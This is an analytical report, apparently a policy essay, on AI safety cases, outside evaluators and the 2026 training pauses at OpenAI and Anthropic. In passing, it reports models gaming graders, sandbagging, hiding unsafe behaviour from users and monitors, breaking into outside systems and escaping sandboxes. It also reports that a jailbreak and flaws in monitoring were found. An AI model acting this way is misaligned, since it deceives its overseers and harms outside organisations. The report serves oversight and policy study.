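Anyone who wants development to halt until models are proven safe has to say what would count as proof. Nobody can prove that a complicated machine will never hurt anyone, so regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants want good evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. In many dangerous industries, companies present this evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes fine-tuning a model and adding safeguards, so a company might need to make or revise a case for an update as well as for a new model.

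### A safety case for one update

A safety case has four main parts: a claim about a system in stated conditions, a level of acceptable risk, evidence, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Suppose a company has retrained an agent that writes software for customers, and wants to show that it won't break into other organisations' computers. With invented figures, a very short case might run like this:

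1. **Claim:** Customers can use the updated agent inside the company's sandbox without serious danger to outsiders.
2. **Acceptable risk:** The agent breaks into an outside system at most once in 10 million tasks.
3. **Argument:** A break-in happens only if the agent attempts one and the safeguards fail to stop it. If it makes an attempt in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, and the safeguards miss fewer than one attempt in 1,000, break-ins will occur in fewer than one in 10 million tasks.
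4. **Evidence:** The agent attempted no break-ins in 30,000 test tasks. Testers then ordered it to try 3,000 times, and the safeguards stopped every attempt. Each result supports the corresponding figure with about 95% confidence.

The arithmetic is correct, but every part of the case could still fail. The claim covers only customers who keep the agent in the sandbox, and some will connect it to their email. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the acceptable risk permits about 36 break-ins a year. The evidence may come from tasks easier than customers' real work.

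A less obvious weakness of the argument is that it assumes the safeguards work as well against the agent's own attempts as against those the testers ordered. An agent acting on its own might try only when it has found a gap in the sandbox. If the safeguards stopped nine out of ten of these attempts, the real risk would be one in 100,000, which is 100 times the acceptable level.

The company must also decide how much evidence from the previous version it can reuse. It should repeat the 30,000 tasks, since retraining can change a model's behaviour in unexpected places. It could reuse the sandbox test results only if the sandbox is unchanged and the new agent is no better at escaping than the old one.

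### Lack of ability, safeguards and trust

Researchers rely on three main types of argument in safety cases for AI. The simplest is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. If a model can't carry out a cyberattack even with expert help and the best tools, the intentions of the model and its users hardly matter. Capability thresholds depend on this argument, which fails if testers don't draw out the model's full ability, or if the model deliberately does badly, which GPT-6 Astra could do undetected when instructed to. The argument also stops being available as models improve, and OpenAI can't use it for Astra in cybersecurity.

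A company can argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm, and the natural test is to attack them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did this with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak that gave them access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

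Something similar happened with OpenAI's internal monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI reported patching every flaw that affected its safeguards in use, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In both cases, outsiders had good evidence about the original version but had to rely on OpenAI's account of the changed one.

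The third argument is that the model can be trusted: it could do harm and might get past the safeguards, but it won't try. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI gives an idea of what this would take. As thezvi reports, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out such behaviour.
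- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is much less reassuring if a model can plan sabotage without leaving signs in its reasoning. There is already some evidence against trusting recent models this far. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

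As models become more capable, companies can no longer use the first argument and have to rely on the other two, which are harder to support. Combining the two makes a stronger case, provided they don't fail for the same reason. Deception could make both fail, because a model that could fool its monitors could also appear trustworthy when it wasn't.

### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

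OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training on 28 September 2026. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training at which problems with its agents had repeatedly arisen. The guidelines require documentation before each run, which OpenAI wrote would ideally amount to a full safety case. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because AI systems develop new complexities at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI nonetheless listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, so a document it calls a safety case may be much weaker than one in aviation.

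The first of the three layers of protection in the documentation is training. Staff and AI agents look for flawed tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating, and correct the scoring to penalise such attempts. According to The Indian Express, the scoring software should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that raises its score, and the monitors would lose their best evidence.

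The second layer is containment. OpenAI recommends testing its sandboxes, and every service a model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of the internet, by having partly trained versions of the models attack them. It also wants tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The third layer is monitoring, with a deadline for responding to each priority alert. If nobody responds in time, the run should pause automatically, which the run that reached the internet a week earlier had failed to do.

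*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report by 卜, also describes how OpenAI wants the case challenged. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the people training the model must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors and internal bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can examine the documents. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings and promptly notify affected outsiders.

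On paper, this is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to the chief executive. The written dissent is especially useful because it gives someone the job of disagreeing. But the people with a veto are executives of the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recommends extending the veto to the board and technical staff, and counting a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Counting blocked attempts would help because they are much more common than disasters and show whether the first layer of protection is working.

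The guidelines' biggest omission may be a numerical risk threshold. The account of them describes no level of acceptable risk, and without one, two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to proceed. OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

### Why testing cannot rule out a rare catastrophe

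Aviation shows how far testing alone falls short of proving that a system is safe enough. US and European regulators expect each type of catastrophic system failure on large passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the usual rule of thumb, demonstrating this through flying alone would take three times that many hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 340 years of flying day and night to reach those three billion hours.

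Manufacturers therefore calculate much of the answer. They measure how often individual parts fail, and they install backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers then look for anything that could disable both at once, such as a shared power supply.

AI developers can't yet calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A model's weights don't have known failure rates, and a language model used as a monitor may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors. If so, multiplying their error rates would make the system look far safer than it is.

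Aviation regulators don't expect manufacturers to measure a failure rate for flight software either. They require a strict process for writing and checking it, in which engineers trace the code to written requirements. OpenAI's guidelines also rely on process, but nobody can trace a model's billions of weights to requirements in the same way.

Tests cover only the conditions in which the company ran them, no matter how many it runs. Agents that behave well when working alone on one-hour tasks may still behave badly on tasks that last a week or involve other agents. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, so their findings needed updating almost as soon as they had finished.

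Models that recognise tests cause a different problem. In a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, models tried to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human group. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and OpenAI has reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

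Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, UA.News reported. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 100 tasks that it believes are real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only one test in 1,000. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the rate on tasks the model believes are real.

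Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, as OpenAI found when it compared the two, so a company can't correct its scores by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level at which this blocks further progress. That is sensible, but if developers count only the cases where a model writes that it suspects a test, they could easily lower the number by training it to stop saying so. Making tests harder to tell from real work would be better.

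Finally, nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of. thezvi raises this worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which require developers to list the remaining risks. The Hugging Face attack is an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. A developer whose safety case covered each agent separately could have been right about every danger it listed and still missed the danger of agents acting together.

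Barriers that work whatever the cause are probably more useful than the few dangers a person writing a dissent might add to the list. An agent without internet access can't attack an outside company, whether to cheat on a test or to help other agents. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI companies to have backup systems like those of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

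### Who checks the evidence

A company can leave inconvenient evidence out of a safety case, so someone else needs to check the case. Outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, usually get a model shortly before its release. They can find out what the model does, but not why the company trained it that way or which internal results the company ignored. Auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures, and laws increasingly require these auditors to be outsiders. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and could both test the model and check whether the company followed its procedures.

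In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give evaluators employee-like access. This was meant to let them verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic came fairly close. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Excluding the models' design might matter if METR needs to know how a model works internally to judge whether its written reasoning can be trusted.

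OpenAI had already tried this kind of access during the three-week review of its monitoring system. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed.

The four agreements OpenAI signed in November offer better terms for publication but are still much narrower than Altman's pledge. METR's study of one large training run covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

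| | Promised in September | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ongoing and like an employee's | Internal systems on a par with the company's risk teams, with three exclusions | Material for agreed questions, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Like an employee | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the exclusions | Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
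| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Checking that the company keeps its safety commitments | Yes | METR can publish assessments of the company's practices | In none of the four projects, according to thezvi |

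The most serious gap is in the last row. A safety case for a training run assumes that staff answer alerts, keep complete records and pause when the rules require it. If nobody independent checks this at OpenAI, part of the case depends on the company's own assurances, even if the research on its models is excellent.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information and denies that their safety concerns played any part, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the terms of the November agreements largely support Balesni on access.

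Anthropic also says evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR seems to meet these conditions reasonably well, but Anthropic's other evaluators do not meet all of them. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

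Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but it pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

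Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Bank examiners answer to a public authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and its main power is to publish.

### Is proportionate evidence enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic both think developers can continue if they match their evidence and protections to the danger. OpenAI's reviews at each stage follow this principle. In a second essay quoted by thezvi, Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but argues that the right choices can make them very small. InfoCom reported that for the first of OpenAI's proposed capability limits, measured partly by perplexity, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether the company can still monitor its models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according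 to the same report.

Good practical reasons support this view. An update that changes how a chatbot formats tables doesn't need the evidence required for an agent with access to a bank's computers. Demanding near-certainty for every update would also delay repairs to models that are already causing harm.

Critics doubt that anyone can estimate the danger well enough to say what evidence would be proportionate. thezvi supports OpenAI's guidelines but thinks even following all of them would not produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi also points out that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely but does not explain how the company would know when that was the case.

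Much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst outcome could be. thezvi would accept some expected damage from training if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but not if the damage could be unlimited. This distinction is useful. When a company can limit, detect and pay for the harm, proportionate evidence is workable today because mistakes provide better evidence for next time.

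A company can't learn this way from an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose each new frontier model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing one, and the industry released 20 models a year. The chance of a catastrophe would be about 2% a year, or roughly 18% over a decade. If the chance per model were one in 100,000, the risk over a decade would be about 0.2%, but no company could reliably tell these two cases apart with present methods. The critics are right that no adequate proof is available for models that could plausibly do such damage.

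A halt on work on these models until someone proved them safe would therefore last indefinitely, unless the rule imposing it defined what evidence would be enough. OpenAI argues that international standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and minimum requirements for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. A standard used to decide when work can restart would also need to state how much risk is acceptable and who outside the company decides whether the evidence meets the standard.

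## Company promises to stop, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set security and deployment measures for each. The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised that if it became able to build models of a certain level before it could meet that level's measures, it would pause the training of more powerful models or delay their release. This conditional commitment applied regardless of what rivals were doing.

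The October 2024 version kept the commitment but reworded it to say that Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Both versions allowed exceptions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

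### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic described a collective action problem: if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

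The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work and systematic alignment tests, but doesn't guarantee that these will meet the recommended standard.

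An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
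- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** If all of them can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- **One competitor adopts a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither duty to delay applies in a close race where one rival is careless. That is probably when a pause would matter most, and also when it would hurt Anthropic most. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported Dario Amodei saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the first duty will seldom apply.

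Anthropic did make it harder to use careless rivals as an excuse for going ahead. If it justifies continuing largely because other companies' models create the same risks anyway, its Risk Report must compare its protections with theirs and explain the benefits of continuing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

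### Was a promise broken?

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the change in public. He said he had always seen the 2023 text as a first version of a new kind of risk management and had expected later versions to change it fundamentally. He also thought the old rules had created bad incentives around declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it, which is a weakness of conditional commitments.

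His main argument was political. He had hoped that governments wanting to reduce AI risk would adopt voluntary policies as a minimum standard for regulation, and had thought that otherwise those policies might be the best available protection. By early 2026 he judged that political support for slowing AI as much as safety required was far weaker than he had hoped, and he feared that asking for too much could be harmful. He agreed that the matter couldn't be left to the companies.

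Critics replied that people had relied on the promise and some had chosen their careers because of it. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Semafor reported that a board member used the same image to explain what the company was giving up. Karnofsky accepted that the complaint was probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He pointed out that his own earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses.

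By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so it did not break the promise by carrying on after the condition for stopping was met. But a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected stopping to become expensive, so the critics' complaint has force even though the policy had always been open to revision. Karnofsky's political argument also quickly became outdated. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that by November a voter backlash against AI had helped to define the US midterm elections.

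### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a clause about competitors since April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first meet four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the other developer has really done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
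3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is narrower than Anthropic's revision, since OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to act. The fourth condition offers little protection by itself, because almost any safeguard would meet it if the rival had none. Protection therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which OpenAI assesses for itself. Several developers could also each correctly conclude that relaxing their own requirements would add little to the total risk, and together make the world considerably more dangerous.

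### Hugging Face and the summer holds at OpenAI

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

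Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls and others needed further changes, so the pause had no single end date.

The second hold began on 7 August and covered work on Astra that didn't meet OpenAI's stricter security requirements. A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so that research on controlling Astra could restart before the rest.

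On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two more stops. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it extended its monitoring and attacked its research environments to find weaknesses. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs provided more evidence that the models were aligned and the safeguards worked. It started that run on 28 August.

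In its post, OpenAI gives both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), though it said the attack had shown how urgent they were.

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level, and OpenAI applied that commitment loosely. According to Axios, OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, and the Astra training that met its security requirements continued throughout. OpenAI could fairly say that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. But when it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it declared the safeguards sufficient the same day, so it never announced a complete stop to Astra's development.

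### The September network incident

The next pause was broader. After the network incident of 20 September, in which the model in training reached a public chatbot, OpenAI ended the affected run and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The incident seems to have done little damage, which makes this the most cautious of OpenAI's pauses. But it happened despite the controls OpenAI had added in August, and the run failed to stop automatically, so OpenAI had reason to doubt its whole containment system. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, connects the pause with a series of security incidents. Around the same time, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

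### Anthropic's summer halts

Anthropic had similar accidents. It examined 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during hacking tests. It stopped external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

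Anthropic did not disclose these halts until about 1 September. Less than two weeks earlier, it had said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pauses differed, since OpenAI had stopped training on all its latest models intended for deployment. But anyone who relied on Anthropic's August statement would have underestimated the problems it had that summer.

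Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had built a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

### Anthropic's November decisions

On 30 November Amodei announced several restrictions at once, and some headlines ran them together. They affect different stages of a model's life.

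Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is using the time to move more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and to train its most sensitive models on restricted clusters so that their weights are harder to steal. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adopting major changes to its training methods, it is also checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

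Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This pause has a clearer purpose than the training delay, but Anthropic has not said how well the classifiers must perform before the pause ends. Johnson reported that the company also restricted staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

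Under the last restriction, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Safety work is exempt and can begin as soon as the model is approved for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

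A 14-day wait slows research very little. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. With it, they could do 14 days of their current work in a little under 12, so by waiting they would lose about two days of progress. With a 90-day wait they would lose about 15. The loss is smaller still if Anthropic spends part of the 14 days on tests it would have run before internal use anyway. The main benefit of the wait is time to find faults, and two weeks may not be enough to find those that appear only in long tasks.

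### The pauses compared

The table leaves out individual model releases that OpenAI withheld. It also leaves out the suspension of Fable 5 in June, which Anthropic carried out because of a government order.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Trigger | Condition for resuming, or work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | Varied by job | Hugging Face attack | Each type of work had to meet new security controls |
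| OpenAI, July (disclosed) | Staff access to an unreleased model for long tasks | Not given | Model posted results on GitHub against instructions | New tests and safeguards; access returned in limited form |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Many jobs still stopped on 18 August | Possible Critical rating in hacking | Move to more secure systems |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring |
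| OpenAI, August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Same | Evidence of alignment and working safeguards from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Model in training reached the internet | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer | External and in-house hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | Brief for in-house tests, several weeks for training | Break-ins at three organisations | Tighter network access, automatic blocking of escape attempts |
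| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Misuse classifiers below standard | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not given | Need for more testing and control | Further tests, stronger monitoring |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | No incident; a higher safety standard | Satisfactory progress by January |
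| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model in research on later models | 14 days | Concern about AI building its own successors | End of the waiting period |

### Stopping on their own terms

In February, Semafor reported, an Anthropic executive defended dropping the pause commitment by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By the end of the year both companies had stopped important work without waiting for competitors. A company can evidently pause for some weeks despite competition, but it may not be able to pause for six months, which neither has tried.

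Most of the stops followed an accident or a worrying test result. The exception is the delay to pre-training, though Anthropic announced it under considerable pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

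The companies also decided when to restart. "Confidence" and "satisfactory progress" are not measurable conditions, and neither company let an outsider rule that they had not been met. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after imposing it, as Anthropic did with its summer halts, so nobody outside could watch the companies apply their conditions. A postponed start is even harder to verify, because frontier projects often run late for ordinary reasons. METR now has employees inside Anthropic with wide access to its systems, and could check whether the company was ready to begin in November and what has changed by January.

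It is also unclear how much the pauses set the companies back. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", and if the nearest rival were three months behind, a complete stop of that length would use up half of Anthropic's lead. Neither company has published a figure for the cost of its pauses. Investors were not alarmed by Anthropic's delay, and ABC News reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced it. Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption, which Nolan describes, may have contributed to the rise.

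### What continued

Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pre-training delay does not affect the models Anthropic already offers. The company's smaller-scale research also continues. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with the help of AI. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as three months did before. A delay of fixed length therefore holds back more progress than it used to, but the research that continues also achieves more.

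Both companies kept releasing models. OpenAI began selling Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic updated its Mythos and Fable models during the autumn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, when OpenAI's 11-day pause was probably still in force. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and so a weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google also had reason to be cautious. According to KTVU, it disclosed in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. InfoCom reported that when OpenAI later defended its September pause, it said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing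 whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

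## The arguments for and against halting development

The pauses of 2026 were mostly short, and the companies that imposed them chose when to end them. Campaigners have wanted much larger pauses since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Later proposals range from a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, to a short wait before each new model is used to help build the next.

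### What each proposal would stop

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", while other AI research continued. The letter gave no test for ending the pause, only the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

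The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) has a narrower target and a stricter condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Companies could keep improving models below that level, but the statement includes no test for when a training run is about to pass it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

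People inside the companies have asked for less than a halt. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Scientific American reported that the company cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies signed a letter about automated AI development. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the signatories asked for government backing of international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The employees did not ask anyone to stop yet.

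On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan, and both plans would let development continue under conditions.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | When work could go on | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they failed to act |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
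| Casar and Sanders's bill | Superintelligent AI | Never | US law |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No condition needed | Governments would support work on the tools |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Models that fail safety tests; early use of a much more capable model to build its successor | After passing the tests; after 60 to 90 days | US law |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past agreed limits of capability | Once the developer shows that it has sufficient safeguards | Agreed industry standards, with no enforcer named |

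### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps: embedding evaluators in each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

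Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Common Dreams and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language report, give their main content:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Public agencies or licensed outsiders test models and can block their training or deployment.
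3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.
5. **Pacing.** A company meets set safety thresholds before it advances its models further.

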